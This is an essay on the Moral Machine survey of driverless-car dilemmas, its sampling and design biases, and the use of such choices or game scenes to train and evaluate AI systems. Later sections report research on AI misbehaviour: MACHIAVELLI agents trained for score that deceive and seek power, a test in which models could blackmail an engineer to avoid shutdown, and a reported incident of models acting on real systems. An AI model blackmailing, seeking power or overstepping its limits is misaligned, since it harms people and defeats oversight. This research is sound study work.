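A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six factors, with two dilemmas for each: whether the characters are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The remaining dilemma combines characters at random. The site also varies three other factors throughout: whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether one group is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. At the end, users see which character they spared most and how their priorities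 compare with other people's, and they can share this summary with friends.

Because the details vary at random, researchers can use conjoint analysis to estimate each factor's influence separately. Averaged over all the other details, the share of cases in which users spared the younger group was 0.49 higher than the share in which they spared the older one. Since one group always survives and the other always dies, the two shares add up to 1, so users spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. Users chose staying on course 53% of the time and swerving 47%, a difference of only 0.06.

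Users most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, had higher status, were fitter or were women. They weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to let the car stay on course.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America and France. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets than the others did, and a stronger preference for women and fit people.

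The country results are much less precise than the worldwide ones. The smallest country in the analysis had 101 respondents and the largest had 448,125. If each of the 101 completed one session, they answered about 200 dilemmas about age, so that country's estimate is uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction. This matters for studies that analyze countries separately, such as *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which fits a preference model to each country.

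### Who answered

Nearly 493,000 users filled out an optional survey about themselves. About 70% were male and 28% female, and most were in their 20s or 30s and had been to college. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this sample does not represent the public, but argue that it resembles the people most interested in driverless cars and most likely to buy them early. That might be enough for a car maker, but it is less helpful for learning what people in general value.

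How visitors reached the Moral Machine may matter as much as their age and sex. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza, two of the site's creators, recall that they modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. It twice reached the front page of Reddit, and other waves of visitors were fans of online celebrities who film themselves playing games. Many people probably came to be entertained, so the play frame may have affected their answers even though the Moral Machine is a research site.

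The researchers checked whether the results depended on how people used the site. Its 2.3 million users made about 17 decisions each on average, but some returned for many sessions and others left halfway through one. Some may have changed their approach after seeing a summary of their choices. So the researchers repeated the analysis with only each user's first completed session, and again with only the sessions that led to a completed survey. Both times, the preferences were in the same direction and of similar size. The direction was also the same on phones and computers, and whether or not users opened a written description of the scene.

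These checks make it unlikely that a few enthusiasts or a confusing screen produced the main results. But each check compares visitors with other visitors, so it can't show how people who never visited the site would have answered.

A separate part of the website presents classic trolley dilemmas, and its results suggest that the audience or the format can strongly affect the answers. *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, by Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues, reports that 69% of the users selected from this part were male, and that young adults heavily outnumbered older people. Among American users, 55% chose to push the man off the footbridge, as did 43% of Russian users. In the virtual-reality studies, only 10% to 30% of those who read the footbridge dilemma called pushing acceptable. The website uses drawings and has a different audience, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the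 gap.

### What reweighting can correct

Researchers can partly correct an unbalanced sample by weighting each group to match its share of the population, which statisticians call post-stratification. Suppose a sample is 75% male, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women choose a particular option. The overall share is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

If the population has equal numbers of men and women, the corrected share is

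0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%

Each man's answer now counts two-thirds as much as before, and each woman's counts twice as much.

Awad and colleagues divided the American users who had taken the survey into 280 groups by age, gender, income and education, and weighted the groups to match census data. Only the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers changed noticeably.

Reweighting makes little difference when groups answer similarly, as they did here. With other traits equal, being male lowered the probability of sparing women by only 0.06, so reducing the share of men from 70% to 50% would raise the average probability by only about 0.01. None of the traits in the survey reversed a preference. Conservatives and progressives, for example, leaned the same way on all nine factors, though sometimes to different degrees.

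Post-stratification assumes that participants answer as non-participants in the same group would have. Awad and colleagues admit that women who chose to visit the site may differ from women who did not. They might differ in their wish to play with dilemmas, which the survey did not measure.

Suppose 20% of the population enjoy playing with dilemmas but make up 80% of the sample because they are the ones who visit such sites. The table shows how this could produce the figures in the example above.

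| | Playful people who choose the option | Others who choose it | Share in the sample | Share in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 65% | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Women | 45% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Men and women weighted equally | 55% | 30% | 50% | 35% |

Correcting for gender moves the estimate from 55% to 50%, but the true share is 35%. To remove the remaining error, researchers would have to measure playfulness in the sample and know how common it is in the population, but census data don't cover whether people enjoy moral dilemmas. Playfulness would bias the estimate unless playful people chose the option as often as everyone else.

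### Which players a game records

With games, even deciding which population the sample should match is hard. According to the Entertainment Software Association's *Two-Thirds of Americans Play Video Games Every Week* (2026), 212.3 million Americans play every week. It also reports that 53% of players are male and 46% female. The trade group's full report, *Essential Facts About the U.S. Video Game Industry* (2026), gives an average age of 37.

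But these people play very different games. PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile dominates US gaming as weekly player base reaches 212 million* (2026) reports that 80% play on mobile devices, where puzzle games are the most popular type, while action games and shooters are more popular on consoles. Puzzle games rarely include moral choices, such as whether to rob a merchant. Surveys cited in *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play* found that men were more likely to play role-playing and action games, and women were more likely to play puzzle, social and simulation games. A female hero does not necessarily balance the audience. YouGov's *Do female protagonists bring more women gamers to the table?*, based on an October 2025 poll, reports that the share of men who had played Shadow of the Tomb Raider was nearly twice the share of women.

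An analyst could weight a role-playing game's records so that women make up 46% of them. This would help only if the women who play that game make the same choices other female players would, including those who play only puzzle games on their phones. Demographic weights would also miss most of the variety among players. *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play* finds that individuals differ far more than demographic groups do.

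Correcting for a survey's gender imbalance can be unreliable when few women responded. In Lange's survey on moral choices in games, 88% of respondents were male and only about 10% were female. Among women who play these games only once, 74% took the good path, compared with 59% of all one-time players. Giving men and women equal weight would raise the 59% to about 66%, but the 74% probably comes from about 40 women and could easily be off by 13 percentage points. Among people who replay games, women chose the good path the first time exactly as often as the group overall.

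Late choices in a long game come only from players who are still playing. Lange cites a completion rate of only about 10% for the western Red Dead Redemption. Suppose 60 of 100 players always spare merchants and 40 always rob them. By the last chapter, half of the merciful players and three-quarters of the robbers have quit, leaving 30 merciful players and 10 robbers. The share of merciful choices has risen from 60% to 75%, although no player has changed how they choose. An analyst can discover this by checking how the 40 remaining players chose in the first chapter, but can't know what the others would have done in scenes they never reached.

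Some players quit for moral reasons. Several of Lange's respondents said that a torture scene in Grand Theft Auto V, which players have to complete to continue the story, went too far. Someone who switches the game off at that point has refused to torture a character, but their telemetry looks the same as that of a player who quit out of boredom.

Heavy players also distort the record because they make a disproportionate share of the choices. Suppose ten of 100 players make 500 choices each and spare merchants 40% of the time, while the other 90 make 20 choices each and spare them 80% of the time. The ten heavy players supply 5,000 of the 6,800 choices, so only 51% of all choices are merciful, even though the average player is merciful 76% of the time. A studio deciding which scenes to improve may want the 51% figure, but anyone studying players' values should give each player equal weight.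 The Moral Machine researchers did something similar by using only one session per user.

### The option to treat people equally

Even a representative sample can't reveal a preference that the available answers leave out. A Moral Machine user who believes a car should ignore gender still has to choose which group dies.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray tested whether the available answers affected the results. They recruited American and British samples that roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. One group of 1,129 people had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Another 1,223 people could also say that cars should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

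The forced answers closely matched the overall pattern in the Moral Machine data, which suggests that the site's unusual visitors were not the main reason for that pattern, at least in these two countries. Giving people one more answer to choose from changed the result far more than correcting the sample did.

Under the model, both figures can come from the same people. If randomness is 1 and people rank saving women 2 units above saving men, and equal treatment another 4 units above saving women, then 88% save women when they must choose between men and women. When equal treatment is available, 98% choose it and about 2% save women. The forced question would also give 88% if people ranked equal treatment 4 units below saving women, so we can't tell from it whether they want equal treatment at all.

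A forced choice can make a tie-breaker look like a moral principle. People may favour women because of an old custom about who leaves a sinking ship first, yet reject a law requiring cars to kill men rather than women. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the site made users choose between Black and white pedestrians. They argue that the answers might reveal racial bias but would not show that people want racist cars on the road. In a further study of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only factors such as the number of people in danger to one that also considered personal features such as age, gender and status.

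### The reply

Awad and his co-authors answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that a user who wanted cars to ignore age could choose by some other rule, such as always keeping the car on course. If millions had done so, the analysis would have found no preference for the young. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that forced choices automatically produce a preference. But users would have to apply such a rule consistently through a series of pictures that draw attention to age, and someone who thinks age should not matter may still save the child when they have to choose.

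They also object that the added option mentioned only treating lives equally, while the other two answers mentioned killing. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and asked 843 more people whether cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, so the wording clearly mattered. Even so, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. But 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

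The reply adds data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, users could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 users, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, legality, number, or humans against pets. The sliders clearly contradicted the choices only on status, where users had tended to save people of higher status but said that status should not count.

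The sliders are a fairer test than the forced choices, but they may understate support for equal treatment. Each slider started at a position based on the user's own decisions, so someone who had saved mostly children had to move it to reach the middle. People tend to stay near a starting point, and some may have wanted to look consistent with their earlier decisions. The researchers found the same pattern when they analysed only the sliders that users had moved, but a user can move a slider and still stop too close to where it began.

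Both sides accept that people may save a wealthy pedestrian and then say that wealth should not matter. One interpretation is that the choice reveals what they value and they say otherwise because it sounds good. Bigman and Gray take the statement more seriously, because a person can have a bias and sincerely reject it. Their view is more convincing when the question is which rule a car should follow, since people are then being asked to approve a rule, not to show how they instinctively react. It is less convincing as a guide to how they would treat a poor person themselves.

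### What the car would actually do

People who want a car to treat everyone equally can still disagree about where it should steer. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) prefer the term "impartiality", which means only that personal characteristics do not influence the decision. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can swerve only into a man. An impartial car could stay on course and kill the woman, choose at random, or alternate between men and women from one accident to the next. Only the random choice gives both people the same chance of survival.

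Paulo and colleagues had 102 people answer nine questions that combined these three rules with dilemmas about gender, status and age. Each question let participants save one person, save the other or follow one of the impartial rules. Overall, they chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. They chose it 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

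Some people who let the car stay on course may have disliked making it swerve, whoever was in the way, so that answer is weaker evidence of impartiality than choosing at random. But since all three rules attracted a majority overall, a dislike of swerving can't explain the whole result.

The dilemma mattered more than the rule, as the comparison with the earlier studies shows.

| Characteristic | Most common slider setting | Chose to ignore it in Bigman and Gray's reworded question | Chose an impartial rule in the study by Paulo and colleagues |
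|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Equal treatment | 93% | 90% |
| Social status | Equal treatment | 85% | 74% |
| Age | Save the young | 61% | 41% |

All three methods suggest that most people want cars to ignore gender and status, so the preferences in the Moral Machine data are a poor guide to the rule people would approve for these two characteristics. The results for age conflict. With Bigman and Gray's original wording, 77% chose equal treatment of young and old. Support fell as the questions described the consequences more explicitly, and in the latest study 59% wanted to save the young. That study had only 102 participants, too few to establish the exact share, but together with the sliders it suggests that many people want cars to favour children.

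### Other missing answers

The Moral Machine also left out the option to drive more slowly and stop safely. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that they did this on purpose because users would otherwise have avoided the dilemma. This is reasonable in an experiment about conflicting priorities, but the answers therefore don't show how much people care about safe driving compared with choosing the right victim.

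The site also shows every death as certain, whereas real cars mostly distribute risk. A car that moves away from a cyclist may endanger its own passenger by moving closer to a truck. Awad and colleagues imagine two driving programs that would each kill 20 people where ordinary cars kill 100. One kills 15 passengers and five cyclists, and the other kills one passenger and 19 cyclists. Saving the larger group in every Moral Machine dilemma doesn't show which program a user would prefer, because both kill the same number of people.

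The selection of dilemmas affects the size of the results. In the main analysis, a dilemma about age always set a younger group against an older one. The researchers later added dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, in which users cannot favour the young. Awad and colleagues expect that giving the added dilemmas equal weight would halve the estimates for age, gender, fitness, status and species. The estimate for age would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25 without any user changing their mind. Such estimates are useful for comparing factors within the same set of questions, but they do not measure how much people care about age in general.

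Games also limit the answers players can give. One of Lange's respondents complained about joining the thieves' guild in the fantasy game Skyrim almost without noticing, and then being unable to report the thieves or tell them to stop. Telemetry would record this player as a guild member despite the objection. A player on the forest road who can only rob the merchant or give him money cannot wish him good day and walk on. If most players would prefer to walk on, the share who rob him is weak evidence of how many would go out of their way to harm him.

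### Comparison with real conduct

The validity checks that Awad and his team published compare countries, rather than users' answers with the same users' conduct. They found that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its answers differed from American answers (a correlation of 0.49). People in countries with greater economic inequality also showed a stronger preference for saving high-status characters. The researchers regard these links as support for the platform's external validity.

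The links make it hard to dismiss the answers as random clicking. But they don't show that a user who saves the executive treats homeless people worse than a neighbour who makes the opposite choice. A pattern that holds between countries may not hold among the people within each one.

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues argue that they do not need to know how drivers behave. A driver has a fraction of a second and may panic, while engineers can program a car in advance to do what people consider best on calm reflection. This is a sound reason for not copying drivers' reflexes, but it means that answers on the website show which rules people want machines to follow rather than how they would act themselves. Someone who would freeze at the wheel can sincerely believe that a car should save the larger group.

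Researchers could test Moral Machine users with real consequences by asking them to decide which of two strangers loses a bonus, and letting them toss a coin instead of choosing. The coin toss should be an option because some participants in the experiment with real shocks preferred to leave the choice to fate. Paulo and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2021 study by Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, in which participants preferred random outcomes both in hypothetical situations and in ones with real incentives.

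## Training AI models on game and dilemma choices

Some of the Moral Machine's creators have used people's answers on the website to build a system that decides what a car should do in a dilemma. This is an early and well-documented case of using dilemma choices as alignment training data, meaning examples for training an AI system to act according to human values.

### A model of every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that a machine can make ethical decisions by combining many people's opinions, even though philosophers disagree about the principles. They used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people.

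After collecting the choices, the researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of these count the characters of each type, such as girls, doctors and dogs. The other three give the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

The second step was to fit a separate model to each person. The model consists of 23 weights, one for each number, and an outcome's score is the sum of its numbers multiplied by their weights. The probability that the person prefers outcome x to outcome z is

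P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where β is the person's list of weights and β · (x − z) is the difference between the two scores. The function Φ, taken from the normal distribution, turns that difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%. A computer then searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. This is a close relative of the model used here for the merchant.

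In an invented example, one person gives each adult saved a weight of 0.5 and each child 0.8, and nothing else matters to her. Saving two adults scores 1.0 and saving one child scores 0.8, so she saves the adults 58% of the time. A second person also gives an adult 0.5 but gives a child 1.6, so he usually saves the child.

The third step averages the weights over everyone. Here the average weight is 1.2 for a child, compared with 1.0 for two adults. In the fourth step, at the moment of the accident, the car picks the outcome with the highest average score and saves the child. Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights in advance because a car has no time to run 1.3 million models. They also prove that, given their assumptions, the outcome with the highest average score would be a winner under many common voting rules.

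In 3,000 tests with two outcomes each, the averaged model made the same choice as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Averaging therefore rarely gives a different result from a vote, but this doesn't show that the models choose as the people would. The researchers say they could not check that, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would choose collectively.

The researchers could check the method's accuracy on simulated voters because they knew those voters' true weights. With 30 answers from each voter, the fitted models led to the right collective choice 84.3% of the time, and with 100 answers, 92.4%. Moral Machine users gave only about 14 answers each, and many different sets of 23 weights can reproduce 14 answers perfectly. Later work by Kim and others improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, but this means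 each person's model partly describes other people.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that users may have been poorly informed or hasty, but they expect much of the resulting error to cancel out. That expectation is reasonable for random slips, but not for errors caused by a playful mood or by the lack of an option to treat people equally, because these can push most answers in the same direction.

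Some of the same researchers have since applied the method to a decision that participants knew well. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, has to decide which organisations receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible recipients, many answering up to 100 questions, and models trained on their answers predicted roughly 90% of their choices. These participants were choosing a rule for work they took part in. By contrast, *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad described the Moral Machine's original purpose as purely descriptive. Responses to the website were later used to propose a decision rule.

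### When averaging favours the majority

Even if each person's choices could be modelled perfectly, the models would still have to be combined. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a population made up of a majority and a minority, with no disagreement within either group. They represent each group's weights as an arrow, and the angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 0° the groups make the same choice in every dilemma, and at 180° they always make opposite choices.

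The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. If the dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the share of disputes that go the minority's way equals the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
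|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The minority therefore gets less than its share even when everyone answers honestly, and the shortfall is largest when its views differ most from the majority's. Voting on each case would be no better for the minority, since the majority would win every dispute. But the table shows that averaging can be much less of a compromise than it appears.

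Dishonest answers make the problem worse. If the majority knows what the minority will report, it can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average equals its true view. In a summary of the work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Feffer (2023) explains that a stable outcome, in which neither group gains by changing its report, exists only if the majority is large enough and the two groups' views are close enough. In every such outcome, the majority wins all the disputes. Players who don't know their choices will train an AI have no reason to play this way, but an organised group might if a studio announced the plan.

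One alternative is to pick a person at random and use their weights. A 30% minority then prevails in 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. However, Feffer notes that people may not want to be at the mercy of a stranger.

Feffer and colleagues give every person's arrow the same length so that nobody has undue influence. In the original method, the length depends on how consistently a person answers, so someone who clicks almost at random gets small weights and hardly affects the average, while someone who always follows one rule gets large weights. Applied to game records, the original method would reduce the influence of players who see the characters as mere pictures and choose carelessly, but it would also give extra influence to a player who robs every merchant to stay in character as a bandit.

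### Grading models against the Moral Machine

Other researchers use Moral Machine answers to grade AI models rather than train them. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 language models, all now old, on such dilemmas and measured how far each model's nine preferences were from the human ones. Among models with openly available weights, larger ones tended to be closer to the human preferences. The GPT-4 models leaned the same way as people on most factors, but more strongly. For instance, their preference for humans over pets was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people on the same scale.

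Distance from these answers is a questionable measure of alignment. The human preference for people of higher status was about 0.3, so a model that ignored status completely would get a worse grade, even though 85% of the participants in Bigman and Gray's reworded survey wanted cars to ignore status.

### Text games with moral labels

MACHIAVELLI, the largest set of game scenes for testing the morals of AI agents, does not use players' choices. Alexander Pan and colleagues released it in 2023, with 134 text-based games and more than 572,000 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset's labels, which mark whether an action involves, for example, deception, stealing or killing, whether it gains power, and whether it makes other characters worse off.

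These labels come from annotation, including judgments by experts and crowdworkers, not from what players did. An annotator can mark an action as theft without knowing whether players steal for the money or because they are playing a thief. The labels therefore avoid the problems of game rewards and role-play, but they don't show how much players, or anyone else, would give up to avoid stealing.

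Pan and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), the agents trained without ethical limits were the best at achieving their goals but behaved the least ethically. A developer who trained a model to copy successful human players might get a similar result, since players also learn what a game rewards.

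Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to correct such agents without training them again. They trained separate programs, called classifiers, to estimate from the text whether an action involves a particular kind of wrong. The agent then mixes two sets of probabilities:

chance of an action = (1 − α) × chance based on game score + α × chance based on the classifier

At α = 0 the agent chooses actions based only on the score, and at α = 1 based only on the classifier. The researchers tested this in ten games and compared it with the original project's "artificial conscience", which penalises harmful actions during training. In the table, a score of 100 means all available points, and violations and power-seeking are measured relative to an agent that picks actions at random.

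| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for score | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for score, then steered (α = 0.5) | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Trained for score, then steered (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Steering clearly reduces violations, but the fully steered agent scores no better than one that picks at random. Much of the improvement at α = 0.5 also comes with a loss of points, as the score falls by almost half. The artificial conscience removes most of the excess violations while keeping 93% of the points, so on these totals it looks like the better method. But steering needs no retraining and can target one kind of wrong. When fully steered away from killing, agents killed about half as often as the random agent, while those with the artificial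 conscience killed about as often as it did.

Reducing one kind of wrongdoing can increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that as killing and physical harm fell, deception and spying tended to rise, and vice versa, probably because lying was often the alternative to violence in these games. They also used an artificial conscience to steer agents towards wrongdoing, which raised killing and deception nearly to the levels of agents trained only for score. Developers can therefore use the same labels to make an agent behave better or worse.

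*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) cites the results with MACHIAVELLI as evidence that AI systems can embody moral values, because an artificial conscience ranks actions by how morally desirable they are. This conclusion is reasonable if it means that software can apply the annotators' judgments to new scenes. But it leaves open whether those judgments are right, and the article notes that a worthy goal in a game, such as solving a mystery, may require trespassing.

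*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer test built on Detroit: Become Human, shows how much depends on the labels. In it, 12 AI models play android characters in six chapters of the game. Three of the researchers rated each option by whether it protects humans, obeys them and keeps the android alive. In one scene, the android Connor can get information about rebel androids by shooting another android. The researchers rated shooting as preventing harm to humans and refusing as allowing it. A player who refuses out of compassion would therefore get the worst rating for harmlessness, even though the paper describes the scene as a test of whether Connor puts his mission before empathy. The researchers' ratings agreed closely before discussion, but many players could still reject the rule behind them.

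### Learning from commercial games

No developer appears to have published an AI system aligned using players' moral choices in a commercial game, although studios may have tried this privately. In the closest published work, *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to copy how people play. They used 7,907 hours of recordings from Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight each other. The agent learned to predict a player's next button presses from what was on the screen.

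The researchers then compared human players with the agent on whether they fight or flee, explore or use what they already know, and play alone or with others. People varied considerably in how they fought and explored, while the agent's games were much more alike. People often played together, but the agent mostly played alone. "Alignment" in this study means resemblance to human play. Attacking an opponent in Bleeding Edge is part of a match everyone has agreed to, so the records contain little about right and wrong. Still, the agent's uniformity suggests that a system trained on many people's moral choices may fail to reproduce the differences between them.

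In other projects, designers set the goals. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes agents that play parts of the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West in different fighting styles, which they learn from rewards the developers set for each style. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) starts with an agent trained on human play, then adjusts it with artificially generated preferences. The paper adds that other games would generally require feedback from a game designer. In both cases, somebody decides separately what good play is, because recordings of people playing don't show it.

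### Why telemetry alone cannot identify values

Suppose a player spares merchants 73% of the time, with no reward or role involved and randomness set to 1, so her log-odds of sparing a merchant are 1. She may think robbery is quite wrong (a moral difference of 2) but give the game's characters only half weight (w = 0.5), or she may think it is less wrong (a moral difference of 1) and give them full weight (w = 1). Where people count fully, she would choose not to rob them 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. More choices from the same game would not show which case is true.

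Rewards and roles allow many more explanations, some of them much less flattering.

| Explanation of the player's choices | w in the game | Moral difference | Other motives | Spares in the game | Spares when w = 1 and the other motives are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong morals, half applied | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| Weaker morals, fully applied | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Indifferent, but wants the reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
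| Prefers robbery, but is playing a knight | 1 | −1 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

An AI trained to imitate this player would do equally well in the game whichever of the four explanations was true. A developer who tested it only on new recordings from the same game would see no problem.

Some uses of game choices don't require knowing w. If the player's log-odds of sparing a child are twice her log-odds of sparing a merchant, and w is the same in both scenes, then the moral difference for the child is twice as large whatever w is. A system that only chooses between possible victims, as the Moral Machine car does, needs only these comparisons. A system needs w when it has to weigh a victim against something outside the game. Suppose sparing someone means giving up something outside the game worth 1.5 units. The system will spare the person if the moral difference is set at 2, but not if it is set at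 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty extends beyond this particular model. They divide a person into what she wants and a "planner", the way she turns what she wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, which is far more than telemetry provides, any set of wants would be compatible with her behaviour, assuming a suitable planner.

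Three extreme explanations all fit a player who always spares merchants. She may want nothing and act from fixed habit. She may be perfectly rational and want to spare them. Or she may want merchants robbed but always do the opposite of what she wants. The third explanation is implausible, but it predicts her choices as well as the other two do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't help because the absurd explanations are simple too. A realistic account of a person has to include many particular biases, whereas "she wants to do exactly what she does" needs little beyond a description of her behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. This part of the argument is less formal than the first, since simplicity depends partly on the language used to describe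 the explanations.

They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that cannot be learned from behaviour alone. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so the result doesn't mean that values are unknowable. But a developer who infers values from choices has assumed something about the chooser, even if only by using standard software.

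In these terms, w is part of the planner. The merchant model assumes that people tend to do what they want, which excludes the perverse player but still allows all four explanations in the table. Experiments with real victims also assume something, that people who believe someone will get a shock treat the pain as real, but this is much easier to defend than any particular guess about how much a merchant in a game counts.

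### Whether the training would carry over

Even if a developer knew which game choices were good and trained an AI model only on those, the model might still behave well only in games. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models and tested them in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

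Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the AI always behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning about the situation, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not improve results on separate automated audits, which look for bad behaviour in other situations.

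A different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked better. These situations were much less like the test, yet the model improved on it just as much from about 1/28 as much text, and it did better on an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without that step the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

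Telemetry is most like the least successful of these training sets, because it records actions without reasons. It is probably worse for training, since every example in that set showed the right action. Recordings of players thinking aloud, such as those from Fallout 3, include some of the players' reasons, but researchers have far fewer of these recordings. The comparison with these training sets is only an analogy, because Kutasov and colleagues trained on text written by AI models, not on human play.

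Training on fiction doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. Training on invented stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about Anthropic's principles, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. A game's script, in which characters explain why they spare or betray one another, might therefore be better training material than a record of players' choices.

Models can also make different moral choices when only the presentation of a dilemma changes. Li and colleagues gave their 12 models, all released in 2025 or earlier, some of the same dilemmas both as plain text and as scenes from the game with pictures, dialogue and memory of earlier events. Nine of the 12 behaved significantly differently in the two versions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well when given a written summary of a scene will behave well even in the scene itself.

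Players nearly always know when they are playing, and many apply different standards in games than in real life. An AI system that learned both standards would have to identify which situation it was in. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had told models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet and they had acted on real systems.

### Whether choices are values at all

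All these methods treat choices as a record of what people value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, according to *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The second figure probably overstates how common this is among alignment researchers, because Smart and colleagues searched among papers that cite four influential works, most of which are about training models on human preferences.

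There is a good case for training AI models on people's choices, which are easy to collect in large numbers and, unlike answers to "What do you value?", show what people do when two things they value conflict. Choices can also reveal that people describe themselves too favorably, as when someone says that status shouldn't matter but then saves an executive over someone of lower status. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that a car has to do something when its brakes fail, and that if experts can't agree on the principles, the public's choices may be the best guide available. They also quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's views may produce a system that is morally better than any one of those people, because individual mistakes cancel out.

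One argument against training AI models on people's choices is that choices don't fully show the values behind them. Hegemann and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that answers email for a lecturer. The lecturer values consistency and has refused requests for extensions before, so the assistant refuses a student who has had a family emergency. The lecturer would have agreed this time, because care for the student mattered more to him than the rule. They therefore separate values, which guide a person across situations, from goals, which belong to a particular task, and preferences, which rank the options at hand. A preference is evidence about a value but can't be substituted for it.

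Smart and colleagues object more broadly that reducing values to choices between two options removes the culture and circumstances that give them meaning. They also criticise the tendency to treat preferences as universal and unchanging. A person can also reject her own choice. A player might kick the dog in The Great Fire for the points and then regret it. Her choice shows something about her, but a developer who wants to know what she values should give the regret at least as much attention.

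The case against is a convincing objection to equating choices with values, but a weaker one to using choices as evidence of values, because people's statements and feelings are imperfect evidence too. A choice reveals more if the chooser knew what was at stake, had the option she wanted and would stand by the choice afterwards. The employees and volunteers of 412 Food Rescue probably met these conditions fairly well. When a player decides whether to rob a merchant, nothing is at stake outside the game unless someone trains an AI on the choice, and the player usually doesn't know about that.

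### What the records can still support

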